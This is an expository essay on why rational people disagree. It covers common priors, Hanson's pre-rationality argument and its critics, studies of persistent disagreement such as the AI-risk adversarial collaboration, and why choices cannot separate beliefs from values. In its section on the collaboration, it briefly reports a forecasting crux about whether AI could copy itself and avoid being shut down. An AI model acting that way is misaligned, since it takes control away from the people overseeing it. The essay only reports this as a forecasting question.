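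Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, have a better answer to Gul's second point. They state the assumption entirely in terms of what people believe now, with no prior stage. Their main example comes from Gul. Kim knows whether it is raining, but Lee does not and gives rain a probability of either 40% or 50%. Kim thinks these two probabilities are equally likely, whatever the weather. All of this is common knowledge.

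No common prior could produce these beliefs. Kim thinks Lee is equally likely to hold either opinion whether or not it rains, so under a shared prior, Lee's opinion would be unrelated to the weather. The probability of rain would then be the same whichever opinion Lee held, but Lee's two opinions are that it is 40% and that it is 50%.

Yet Kim and Lee agree to disagree only about a quantity more complicated than the probability of rain. Lee does not know whether Kim's probability for rain is 0 or 1, so their probabilities are not common knowledge. The table gives the payments from a contract, with Bonanno and Nehring's numbers multiplied by 100.

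| | Lee gives rain 40% | Lee gives rain 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 22 |
| Dry | 20 | 2 |

Kim always expects the contract to pay 11, since the average along each row is 11. Lee always expects it to pay 12, since 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 20 = 12 at 40% and 0.5 × 22 + 0.5 × 2 = 12 at 50%. Both expectations are therefore common knowledge, and Lee could buy the contract from Kim at a price between 11 and 12.

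Bonanno and Nehring prove that two people's beliefs fit a common prior, in a fairly weak sense, exactly when the two don't agree to disagree about any quantity of this kind. Aumann's results about games need a stronger sense, in which people also have no false beliefs and commonly believe that nobody has any. The result extends mathematically to three or more people, but Bonanno and Nehring are unsure whether the extension can serve as a basic notion in the same way.

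So the common prior assumption has a meaning even if no prior stage ever existed. It means that people never knowingly disagree about anything, including the value of odd contracts. But this only describes people with a common prior, so it won't persuade someone who thinks rational people can knowingly disagree.

### One rational response to the evidence, or several

Philosophers debate much the same question without mentioning priors. Lederman defends what they call the Uniqueness Thesis, the view that a body of evidence permits only one fully rational response. For Bayesians, this means there is only one correct prior. Permissivists think the same evidence can permit several fully rational responses.

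Lederman describes a moderate view, in which only certain groups share a prior, and only on certain subjects. For example, scientists with the same training might share a prior about questions in their field but not about politics.

The case for uniqueness is strongest where people depend on someone else's judgment. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, give the example of jurors. If two jurors heard the same testimony but reached different verdicts because of something about themselves unrelated to the crime, the defendant would have good reason to object. A permissivist can agree that a juror's mood should not matter. But jurors must also decide how far to trust a confident witness, or how much weight to give a coincidence. The testimony does not settle these questions, and a permissivist thinks they may have more than one reasonable answer.

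Cowen and Hanson also argue that permissivists already accept that one person must have the same prior at different times. A person who updates by Bayes' rule today is using the same prior as yesterday. If rational people could have any prior, they could switch to a new one every morning, and almost any series of opinions would count as rational. So permissivists need to explain why Ana today must share a prior with Ana yesterday but not with Ben. If the reason is that yesterday's Ana caused today's, the same reasoning applies to parents and children, and since all humans have a common ancestor, they would all have to share a prior.

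One reply is that Ana bears all her own losses, while she and Ben keep separate money. Suppose a ticket is worth 5 to Ana and 20 to Ben, and a dealer buys it from her for 6 and sells it to him for 19. Ana and Ben each expect to gain 1, but the dealer is certain to make 13. Cowen and Hanson mention that a group can avoid such losses only if all its members offer the same odds. If Ana made both trades herself, because her prior changed overnight, she would be certain to lose 13. When she and Ben make them, neither is certain to lose, so only someone who cares about their combined wealth has reason to complain. The argument is therefore good for people who share their money, such as a married couple, but weak for strangers.

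If there is a single correct prior, we should be able to say something about what it is. Hédoin reports that Harsanyi thought rationality fixes a unique set of probabilities in a given situation and proposed standards for finding them, such as indifference and simplicity. The problem with both standards is that the result depends on how one describes the possibilities.

Objective Bayesians follow a rule of indifference, which is to spread confidence evenly over the possibilities. Aumann's two people applied it to a coin's possible biases. Their prior gives a probability of 1/4 each to getting zero, one, two or three heads in three tosses. But a person could also treat every sequence of heads and tails as equally likely. Three tosses have eight possible sequences, so three heads in a row would have a probability of 1/8. After seeing two heads, someone with the first prior gives a third head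 a probability of 3/4. Someone with the second prior still gives it 1/2, and would even after a thousand heads. Most people would reject the second prior because it makes learning impossible. That is a good reason, but it doesn't come from indifference, because both priors spread confidence evenly.

How simple a hypothesis is depends on the language used to state it. In English, it takes fewer words to say that all emeralds are green than to say that they are green if someone examines them before 2030 and blue otherwise. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that another language could have a single word for the stranger property, and its speakers would need the longer description for what English speakers call green. Measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program has a similar problem, because the length depends on the programming language. Changing the language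 alters every length by at most a fixed amount, so the choice stops mattering with enough evidence, but the prior matters most when there is little evidence.

A defender of uniqueness can reply that one description is right even if nobody knows which. Lederman takes this sort of approach, drawing on the philosopher Timothy Williamson's idea of an "evidential prior", which measures how far any body of evidence supports a claim. This view is coherent, but it does not help Ana and Ben much, since they would learn that at most one of them has the right prior without learning which.

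Hédoin adds a problem that would remain even if everyone knew the correct rule for choosing priors. When an outcome depends on what other people do, its probability depends on what they believe. If Ann wants to predict Bob's behaviour, she should rely on the rule only if she thinks Bob relies on it too, and she cannot learn that from the rule itself. Hédoin suggests that when people do share priors about each other's behaviour, the likely cause is a shared culture, not rationality. If so, people from different communities may lack a common prior without any of them being irrational.

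### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), the economist Robin Hanson begins by asking what a person can consistently believe about where their own prior came from, rather than by comparing different people's priors. Suppose you are convinced that fleas sing, and then learn that you believe this because an experimenter altered your brain. Keeping that belief would seem irrational. Hanson thinks something similar applies to a prior that came from an accident of birth.

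Standard models can't represent this kind of reasoning. Everyone in them is certain of everyone's prior, so nobody can assign probabilities to how the priors arose. Hanson therefore extends the standard model so that each state specifies both a way the world might be and who received which prior. A person's pre-prior is a probability distribution over these larger states. It represents what the person would have thought before knowing who would receive which prior. Different people may have different pre-priors.

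Hanson then proposes a requirement that he calls pre-rationality. If q is Ana's pre-prior and E is an ordinary event, such as the action failing, then:

q(E given who received which prior) = Ana's prior probability of E

Ana's prior should equal her pre-prior updated on who received which prior. She is pre-rational if her opinions about the world and her opinions about her own origins fit together in this way.

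Two results follow almost directly from the equation. First, once Ana knows her own prior, she learns nothing more about E from other people's priors, because the right-hand side contains only hers. Second, if Ana thinks E is just as likely given her and Ben's actual priors as it would be if their priors had been swapped, then their priors must give E the same probability.

Hanson's example is a dispute between two astronomers who know the same data and disagree about whether the universe is open and infinite or closed and finite. Call them Nora and Omar, and suppose that Nora's prior leads her to give an open universe a probability of 80% and that Omar's leads him to give it 20%. If Nora is pre-rational, her pre-prior must satisfy two equations:

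q(open given that Nora has the 80% prior and Omar the 20% prior) = 80%

q(open given that Nora has the 20% prior and Omar the 80% prior) = 20%

Suppose Nora also believes they could just as easily have had each other's priors, whatever the size of the universe. Then she learns nothing about the universe from finding out who got which prior, and the two probabilities on the left must be equal. But they are 80% and 20%, so she has to give up her prior, her belief about the swap or her pre-rationality.

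If Nora gives up the belief about the swap, she must instead believe something remarkable, that the odds of her getting the 80% prior and Omar the 20% one, rather than the reverse, were 16 times higher if the universe is open than if it is closed. The factor is 16 because the odds of an open universe are 4 to 1 in the first equation and 1 to 4 in the second. In effect, she must believe that whatever gave her a prior was responding to the size of the universe. Omar can keep his prior only if he believes the same about his own. They would then disagree about the origins of their priors as well as about the universe, which is what the paper's title means.

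Ordinary biology does not work like that. Suppose Ana and Ben are siblings whose 5% and 20% come from different versions of a gene for optimism. Under the laws of inheritance, they had the same chance of getting the optimistic version, and whether the AI's action was safe did not affect that chance. Hanson concludes that if they accept these laws, priors that depend on which version they got violate pre-rationality. Priors could still depend on traits that all humans share, but those traits would not make one person's prior differ from another's.

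Hanson proves that if a pre-rational person thinks swapping priors with someone else would make no difference to how likely an event is, that person must give the event the same prior probability as the other person does. Pre-rational people who agree on this point about the origins of their priors must therefore have the same priors. Hanson offers pre-rationality as a plausible requirement but does not prove that people have to meet it. The proof also does not establish the factual premise that nature treats people symmetrically. Someone who really did have a specially reliable prior could be pre-rational and still disagree with everyone.

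The factual premise is very plausible for genes but harder to defend for upbringing. A child who grows up among careful observers may well end up with better expectations than one who does not. Hanson accepts that some children may get more out of the culture around them, but counts this as a difference in information, which leaves the argument about priors intact. Counting it this way also means that much of what people would call a difference in starting beliefs is no longer a difference in priors. If Ben is cautious because he trained under engineers who had seen many failures, his caution is partly evidence, and Ana should want to know about it.

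### Objections to pre-rationality

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, shares much of Hanson's intuition but doubts that the formal argument supports it. In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Demski points out that no real person has a pre-prior. Hanson extrapolates one from a person's beliefs, and it is unclear why people who don't reason with pre-priors should accept a rule about them.

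Applying the rule to people's actual beliefs instead also raises a problem. A robot with an explicitly programmed prior may be certain which prior it has. It then gives a probability of 0 to having any other, so it cannot use Bayes' rule to calculate what to believe given that it has a different one, because that would require dividing by zero. Demski considers treating pre-priors as a record of a person's beliefs about such counterfactual cases, but expects this to raise difficult questions about counterfactual reasoning.

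This difficulty is greater for the robot than for Ana. She is not certain what her own prior is, so she gives more than one possible prior a positive probability and can reason about each. People do this when they say they would have had a different religion if they had grown up in another country. Demski wonders what would happen without the assumption that agents know their priors, but does not work it out.

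Demski also discusses an example from the computer engineer Wei Dai. A programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3. The robot gets 2/3 and knows how this happened. To be pre-rational, it would have to think that other coins are more likely to land heads if the programmer's toss went one way than if it went the other. But it knows that the tosses are independent, so it cannot be pre-rational while keeping both its prior and its knowledge about the programmer.

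Demski reads Wei Dai's example as a complaint that pre-rationality requires people to believe that a rational process created them, which is often false. Hanson replied that people should take account of information about how they were created, whether or not their creator was rational. On this view, the robot should treat the story of the coin toss as a reason to abandon 2/3. But the robot can keep 2/3 without breaking any law of probability. Under its prior, the programmer's toss is irrelevant to every other coin, so updating on the story does not change its estimate. Demski thinks something is still wrong with the robot's position, even though the robot has no way out of it. That seems right, and it shows that pre-rationality adds a requirement to ordinary Bayesian rationality rather than following from it.

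Wei Dai also complains that Hanson does not explain what people should do if they find that they are not pre-rational. Suppose Ana and Ben accept that their 5% and 20% come from an accident of inheritance. They now have reason to agree, but it is unclear which probability they should agree on. Averaging the two probabilities gives 12.5%, while averaging the odds geometrically gives about 10.3%. Hanson suggests that relying on traits shared by the whole species may be acceptable, but a commenter on Demski's post saw no reason to think that the average human prior is more accurate than one's own.

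Hanson answered that a complete method for becoming rational is too hard to find all at once, and that he was contributing one requirement towards it. Demski accepts this as a reasonable defence of a new idea, and compares it with John Nash's work, which defined an equilibrium in games without explaining how players would reach one. But Demski adds that if nobody can ever explain how to become pre-rational, that will count against the requirement. Demski's own suggestion starts from a robot whose memory is occasionally damaged by cosmic rays. A designer could build the robot to repair its beliefs when it finds evidence of damage, as long as the damage was not too great. Nobody has yet worked out what sort of prior would let a person make similar repairs after learning about genes or upbringing.

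According to Demski, Wei Dai thinks that if the argument works for probabilities, it should work for utilities too, and Hanson disagrees. Demski thinks it is reasonable for two people to average their beliefs, but not their values, when only genetic chance separates them, but admits that the boundary between beliefs and values is fuzzy.

Suppose Ben's L is 250 and Ana's is 100 because Ben has a gene for anxiety. If L measures how much Ben minds a failure, the gene explains why he minds it so much but does not make him mistaken. If L is his estimate of how wrong it would be to let a failure happen, he is in the same position as the astronomers, and the gene gives him a reason to doubt his estimate. Hanson's argument applies only to questions that have a correct answer, so people who think there are moral facts should expect it to apply to some of the disagreements that others would call differences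 in values.

### Whether people live up to their own standards

Cowen and Hanson try to make progress without deciding which priors are rational. They ask whether people who disagree meet the standards they apply to others, and call a disagreement dishonest if it arises mainly because people systematically break those standards. They are using "dishonest" in an unusual sense, and do not think most people lie about their opinions.

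Cowen and Hanson's "Are Disagreements Honest?" suggests that a single starting belief could account for a great deal of disagreement: each person believes they reason better than other people. It cites a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. People's opinions also depend partly on their mood, how they first heard about a subject and whatever else they happened to be thinking about. Someone who trusts their own reasoning more than other people's will hold on to such an opinion even after learning that others disagree.

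Suppose John and Mary each believe, without any evidence, that they are the better reasoner. John can also accept that if he had been Mary, he would have thought Mary was better. Cowen and Hanson object that priors like John's break a principle they call indexical independence. Under this principle, John's view of who is more likely to be right may depend on their education, intelligence and experience, but once he knows enough about these, it should not also depend on which person he is.

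People seem to apply this principle when they criticise others. They complain about a judge who hears a case in which he has an interest, or a school administrator who picks his own son for an award, even if they accept that both are sincere. So Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that most people have self-favouring priors while disapproving of them, and that typical disagreements are therefore dishonest. Self-deception makes this hard to notice, since each side can attribute the disagreement to the other's bias. Cowen and Hanson add that such priors can be useful, for example when confidence keeps a scientist working on an unpromising project.

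This evidence is indirect. People who distrust a judge with an interest in the case may have no view about priors, and may just know from experience that such judges tend to favour themselves. Many disputes also have no obvious connection with anyone's good opinion of themselves. Ben's 20% is an opinion about an AI system's action, and it is self-favouring only if he keeps it because he trusts his own judgment over Ana's without good reason. He may be doing that, but Cowen and Hanson's argument does not show that any particular person is.

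### Ideal reasoners and actual people

No argument so far derives a common prior from the ordinary rules of Bayesian rationality alone. Harsanyi and Aumann also assume that the same information must lead to the same probabilities, which is the claim in dispute. Defenders of uniqueness also assume that there is a single correct prior, but nobody has been able to specify it.

Hanson assumes less, and what he assumes has some appeal. In his later post *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he asks what you would do if you learned that someone had used a brain probe to change your prior at random a few minutes ago. Most people would want to reverse the change. An ideal reasoner who accepts pre-rationality, and who thinks that priors arise without regard to the truth, has to agree with others whose priors arose in the same way. But an ideal reasoner can reject pre-rationality without contradiction,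 as Wei Dai's robot does, so the claim in the post's title is too strong.

The argument applies less strictly to actual people, but probably with more force. They are uncertain of their own priors, they know a lot about the accidents that shaped them, and they already correct for such influences when they notice that they are tired or in a bad mood. Someone who discovers that a firm opinion comes from family temperament has a reason to hold it less firmly. That is much weaker than an obligation to adopt the same prior as everyone else. People usually cannot separate the effect of temperament on an opinion from the effect of experience, so discarding the opinion would also discard what they learned from experience.

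So if Ana and Ben disagree after seeing the same evidence, an AI that answers to both can't conclude from that alone that one of them must be wrong. It can ask where the 5% and the 20% came from. If Ben's caution comes from failures he has seen, Ana can learn from it. If it comes from something unrelated to how often such actions fail, Ben has a reason to reconsider, and the same applies to Ana's confidence. If neither can say, which is likely, the AI has no grounds for calling either prior a mistake.

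## Whether human disagreement behaves like a difference in priors

If Ana's 5% and Ben's 20% come from different priors, shared evidence should gradually bring their estimates together. If they agree about the risk and differ only in how much they mind a failure, more evidence about the risk won't resolve their disagreement. Giving both sides the same evidence can therefore help show why they disagree, but the test is imperfect because people with different priors can also go on disagreeing indefinitely.

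### When shared evidence brings people together

In 1962, the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version of Savage's point about reasonable priors. According to the summary in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016), two people who agree about which events have zero probability will eventually make the same predictions about future observations.

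In the earlier example, one silent alarm was enough for Ben to approve the action. After three silent alarms in a row, Ana would put the chance of failure at about 0.001% and Ben at 0.006%, a difference too small to affect any ordinary decision. If Ana had started at exactly zero, no number of alarms could have changed her estimate, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, and any multiple of zero is zero.

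Ana and Ben converge because they agree on how the test works. People who disagree about the world often disagree about the instruments too.

### How a little doubt about the evidence keeps people apart

Acemoglu and colleagues modeled people who are slightly unsure how to interpret evidence. In an example of their model with new numbers, an AI system is either sound or faulty, and auditors test it every week for years. Ana starts with a probability of 1/3 that it is sound, and Ben starts with 2/3. Ana is 99% confident that a sound system passes 80% of its audits and a faulty one 20%, give or take one percentage point. Ben is 99% confident that the figures are 75% and 25%, with the same margin. Each leaves a 1% chance that the audits are uninformative and the pass rate could be anything.

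| Long-run pass rate | Ana's probability that the system is sound | Ben's |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.96% | 66.7% |
| 75% | 33.3% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 33.3% | 0.04% |
| 20% | 0.01% | 66.7% |

If the pass rate settles at 80%, it matches what Ana expected of a sound system, and she considers that result almost 5,000 times more likely if the system is sound than if it is faulty. Ben expected about 75% or about 25%, so he concludes that the audits don't measure what he thought they did and returns to his prior. Whatever the pass rate, their final probabilities differ by at least a third.

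Before the audits start, Ana is about 99% sure that she will learn the truth and that Ben won't. Ben is equally sure of the reverse. Making them more confident in their figures or moving the figures closer together does not help as long as the two ranges do not overlap. They can have almost the same view of the audits and still expect never to agree.

This does not contradict Blackwell and Dubins. After years of audits with an 80% pass rate, Ana and Ben both give the next audit an 80% chance of passing. They agree about future audits but still disagree about whether the system is sound, which is what anyone deciding whether to use it needs to know.

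If Ana and Ben had been completely certain of their figures, any long-run pass rate above 50% would have convinced both that the system was sound. But that kind of certainty is odd, because someone certain of 80% who saw 60% over a million audits would attribute the shortfall to chance and never question the 80%. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a university president who hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in it would help a candidate's case for promotion, but two thousand would make the president doubt that description.

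Acemoglu and colleagues proved that in every model where people would eventually agree, adding an arbitrarily small amount of doubt can produce large and lasting disagreement. They did not prove that every kind of doubt does so. In one standard case, the outcome depends on how quickly people's probabilities fall as the pass rate moves away from what they expected. People still end up agreeing if their probabilities fall as fast as a normal distribution does, but may not if they fall more slowly, as in a Pareto distribution. Few people could say which describes their own doubts. Beliefs can also stay close for a long time before separating, so a disagreement that has nearly disappeared may grow again.

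### Experts who argued for eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to resolve a real disagreement of this sort. In April and May 2023, the institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the 11 concerned participants were experts on the subject. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

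The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, which narrowed the gap by about a fifth. So at most a fifth of the gap seems to be a difference in information that people could pass on in eight weeks, and the true figure is probably lower, because many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the rest, since the institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

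The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would close the gap by only about 5% on average, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points that separated the median pair. The two groups also had mostly different best questions.

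The two groups agreed about more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

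The institute traced much of this to broader worldviews. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. This group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. These look like differences in priors, including priors about what counts as evidence, and they resemble Ana's and Ben's disagreement over the audits. But as another reader pointed out, trusting long arguments is a general outlook only if the concerned group trusts them on other subjects too. If they trust them only about AI, they may be defending an idea they are attached to.

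Both groups were forecasting the same event, so in principle their values should not have mattered. But the study was small, and the institute chose people because they disagreed, so the results provide little evidence about how often disagreements are this persistent. Scientists who have worked with their opponents on other subjects report somewhat more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

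Later events have not yet shown which kind of expert to trust. In an earlier tournament, in 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. People can predict the next few years equally well and still disagree enormously about the rest of the century.

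### Investors and bidders

Investors have more to lose from being wrong than forecasters in a study do, because their money is at stake. *Belief Disagreement and Portfolio Choice* (Meeuwis, Parker and colleagues, 2022) examined the investments of millions of American households around the 2016 presidential election. After Donald Trump won, likely Republican households moved money into shares, while likely Democratic households moved money into safer assets.

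Everyone knew who had won the election, so private information is unlikely to explain the trading. Different priors wouldn't explain it either if people agreed on what the news meant, because Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem implies that such people would have no new reason to trade. Meeuwis and colleagues conclude that Republicans and Democrats interpreted the same news using different models of the economy, and they argue against other explanations, such as differences in the risks to people's incomes. This is probably the best evidence that ordinary people disagree in the way Acemoglu and colleagues describe. But an investor might also sell shares because a disappointing election has made risk harder to bear, and portfolios alone can't rule out that change in values.

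Researchers can control people's information more closely in a laboratory. In *Prior Divergence*, Fang, Carp and Shapira (2011) asked 79 business students to bid for a company worth between $0 and $100 a share to its current owner and 50% more to the bidder. The owner knows the value and sells only if the bid is high enough. If every value is equally likely, a successful bid of $60 buys a company worth $30 on average to the owner and $45 to the bidder, so the best bid is $0. The students bid about $57 on average.

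Researchers usually attribute such bids to bad reasoning. Fang and colleagues first asked the students how likely they thought each range of values was. Only 47% of those who had just read that all values were equally likely gave equal probabilities, compared with 36% of those who had not. The difference was not statistically significant. Students who expected high values bid more.

So even an explicit instruction may not give people a common prior, although some of the students may have misunderstood it. Fang and colleagues also report that the students' priors account for 70% of the variation in their bids, but this figure is much less informative than it sounds because they used each student's actual bid to calculate what the student "should" have bid. They took the average value below the actual bid and added 50%. With equal probabilities, the result is always three quarters of the actual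 bid, so the two would match closely even if the student had picked a number at random.

### What happens to policy views when beliefs change

If people disagree about a policy because they have different information, giving them the same information should change their views of the policy. In 2015 the economist Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues published experiments that gave Americans information about income inequality and taxes. The information greatly increased people's concern about inequality but barely changed which taxes and benefits they supported, except that support for the estate tax doubled when people learned how few estates pay it.

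Kuziemko and colleagues found that low trust in government accounted for some of the resistance to changing policy views. Whether a government will spend money well is a question of fact, so someone can accept a new fact and keep the same policy view because of another factual belief that the experiment did not address. The findings are therefore not enough to attribute most views about taxes to values and views about the estate tax to lack of information.

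A newer survey has the same difficulty. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to predict how six policies would affect economic growth and the share of adults in the labour force, and separately asked whether they supported each policy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public responded between October 2025 and February 2026.

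The economists' support did not follow their predictions. They expected a government job guarantee to raise labour force participation more than any other policy, yet only 13.7% of them supported it, compared with 57.1% of the public. They expected more generous unemployment insurance to have no effect on growth or participation, yet 62.3% supported it. Values could explain these patterns, but so could beliefs about poverty, waste or inflation, which the survey's two measures leave out. To show that a policy disagreement comes from values, a researcher would have to ask about every consequence people care about, and nobody has a complete list of those consequences.

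### How much of a disagreement each source explains

Karger and colleagues also measured where the economists' disagreement about growth comes from. Each economist gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast growth both overall and for each pace of progress. They pooled the forecasts and divided the total variance, a measure of how spread out the possible outcomes are, into four parts. For growth in 2030, 78.7% of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given pace of AI progress, and 4.9% from their own uncertainty about the pace. The rest was disagreement between economists, with 16.1% from disagreement about growth at a given pace and only 0.3% from disagreement about the pace.

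So 98% of the disagreement was about what AI would do to the economy. The economists also disagreed about how likely rapid AI progress was. A quarter of them gave it a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. But this had little effect on their growth forecasts, because they expected growth to be only about one percentage point higher with rapid progress. Raising its probability by ten points therefore adds about a tenth of a point to expected growth. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two economists who both assumed "rapid" progress may have imagined different things, in which case the 16.1% includes some disagreement about AI.

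This analysis compares one kind of belief with another, while *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) also includes values. The study used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into premises, including unstated ones the guests seemed to assume. The models then compared optimists with pessimists, found claims that could not both be true, and kept the "root" disagreements, which would remain if the others disappeared. The table gives the average share of each type. The small remainder concerns definitions.

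| Debate | Causes and effects | Forecasts | Current facts | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 40.1% | 25.7% | 19.0% | 11.1% |
| Jobs | 37.8% | 47.8% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| AI companionship | 42.3% | 10.7% | 6.9% | 33.4% |

For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. By contrast, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doubts whether comfort from an artificial partner is as good as comfort from a real one. He does not dispute the finding of Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a chatbot company, that AI companions reduce loneliness.

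Of the available evidence, these shares come closest to answering the question for AI debates, but they do not correspond neatly to information, priors and values. A disagreement about current facts may well come from different information, while one about causes could come from different priors or from years of experience that only one side has. The shares also count premises without measuring how much each one matters. Two people who had settled ten differences in belief could still disagree because of a single difference in values. Values are also easy to miss, because speakers leave them unstated more often than any other type of premise. The models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises, compared with about 9% of the factual ones. The arguments were also made in public, on a podcast where guests mostly discuss science and technology.

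None of the studies divides a disagreement into information, priors and values. The adversarial collaboration suggests that shareable information explained at most a fifth of one gap between its two groups over AI risk. *Why They Disagree* suggests that values are a small part of the public argument about extinction or jobs and a larger part of the argument about companionship. There is no comparable figure for politics, investment or everyday life. The disagreement that remains after people share their evidence could come from different priors, but it could also come from experience they can't put into words, a mistake or loyalty to a group. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups in the collaboration was whether their own peers would change their minds. They might sensibly trust well-informed colleagues, or they might just be reluctant to disagree with them.

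### Beliefs shaped by values, and values that look like beliefs

All of these methods assume that people report what they believe, but on political questions they often don't. In experiments published in 2015, the political scientist John Bullock and colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions whose answers reflect well or badly on one of the parties. Small payments for correct answers, and for admitting ignorance, sharply reduced the gap between the parties. Many people had evidently been using their answers to support their side, so loyalty accounted for much of what would have looked like a difference in belief in a survey. Payment works only when somebody can check the answers, so it would not help with forecasts for 2100.

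People may also sincerely believe what they want to be true, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. This is a standard explanation of why people who believe in conspiracy theories reject evidence against them, but the right evidence can change some of their minds. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which a chatbot answered each person's specific reasons with evidence, and their belief dropped substantially and lastingly. The paper's newer work found a reduction even when people thought they were talking to a human. If these beliefs had rested only on wishes, facts should not have changed them. At least some of the believers seem to have lacked an answer to their own reasons, which general corrections rarely provide.

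Reasonable doubt is also easy to mistake for motivated reasoning. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an economist who thinks that people's behaviour has little effect on their peers and then reads a study that finds a large effect. The economist is likely to suspect the data or the methods. This may be stubbornness, but it is also roughly what follows from Bayes' rule, since a surprising result is more likely than an unsurprising one to come from a bad study. An observer who sees only that the economist dismissed the study cannot tell whether the cause was stubbornness or sound reasoning.

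Even a precise, honest probability leaves out much of what a person believes. In *Dimensions of Disagreement*, Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) distinguish divergence, a difference between people's probabilities, from misalignment, a difference in how they represent the subject. Early astronomers disagreed about whether the Earth or the Sun was at the centre of the universe, but both groups made similar predictions about where the planets would appear. They would have given nearly the same probability of an eclipse on a given date, though for different reasons.

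People with different models can also draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The stars look the same size all year. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre took this as confirmation that the stars were always the same distance away, while those who put the Sun at the centre took it as confirmation that the stars were too distant for the Earth's movement to make a visible difference. Both responses were reasonable, and sharing the observation made each side more confident.

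People often don't notice such differences. Oktar and colleagues cite research suggesting that people hold 10 to 30 different versions of a common concept, such as a familiar animal, but assume that others share their version. A single question can reveal that two people's probabilities differ, but finding out that their models differ takes many questions, especially about situations in which the models make different predictions.

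Suppose Ana and Ben both put an action's chance of failure at 5%. Ana thinks a safeguard would stop most attacks. Ben has no faith in the safeguard but thinks an attack is unlikely. If they then learn that someone is planning an attack, Ben's estimate will rise sharply and Ana's will hardly move. An AI that had recorded only the two 5% figures would have seen no disagreement between them, and it might mistake Ben's refusal to go ahead for a change in his values.

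## Why choices alone cannot separate beliefs from values

If an AI cannot rely on what people say they believe, it could try to infer their beliefs from their choices, and Savage's theory seems to show how. He proved that if someone's choices under uncertainty meet certain consistency conditions, the person acts as if maximising expected utility with a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero point and unit. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti had already proposed in 1937 that the terms on which people will bet on an event reveal how probable they think it is.

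Suppose an AI tries this with Ben. It offers him the ticket that pays 100 if the action fails and raises the price until he stops buying, at 20. At that price he risks 20 to gain 80, so the bet is fair if he thinks failure has a 20% probability.

This calculation assumes that money is equally valuable to Ben whether or not the action fails. Savage's method likewise requires each outcome to be worth the same in every state. Economists call a person's utility state-dependent when an outcome's worth to them varies with the state. For example, Ben may want the ticket partly as insurance. If the cost of repairs made money worth 4.75 times as much to him after a failure, he would pay up to 20 for the ticket even if he put the risk at only 5%.

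### Why more choices do not help

Let p be the probabilities and u the utility function that an observer infers from someone's choices, with p above zero in every state. Take any other probability function q that is also above zero in every state, and use it to define a new utility function v that varies with the state:

v(outcome x in state s) = [p(s) / q(s)] × u(x)

q(s) × v(outcome x in state s) = p(s) × u(x)

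The second line holds for every state and every outcome, so every act has the same expected utility under q and v as under p and u. Therefore, no choice between acts could give evidence for one pair over the other.

In Ben's case, the action has a 20% chance of failing under p, is worth +10 if it works, and L is 100. We can replace 20% with 5% if we multiply every utility by 0.20/0.05 = 4 where the action fails and by 0.80/0.95 = 0.84 where it works. L becomes 400 and the gain becomes 8.4, so the action's expected utility is still −12.

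More choices do rule out some explanations. Ben's original refusal could also have come from a 5% risk and an L of 250. If the AI proposes a second action with the same risk and loss but a gain of 20, someone with those numbers would approve, since 19 − 12.5 = +6.5. Someone with a 20% risk and an L of 100 would refuse, since 16 − 20 = −4. A second refusal therefore rules out a 5% risk combined with an L of 250. It does not rule out a 5% risk altogether, because the rescaled utilities fit both refusals and would fit any others.

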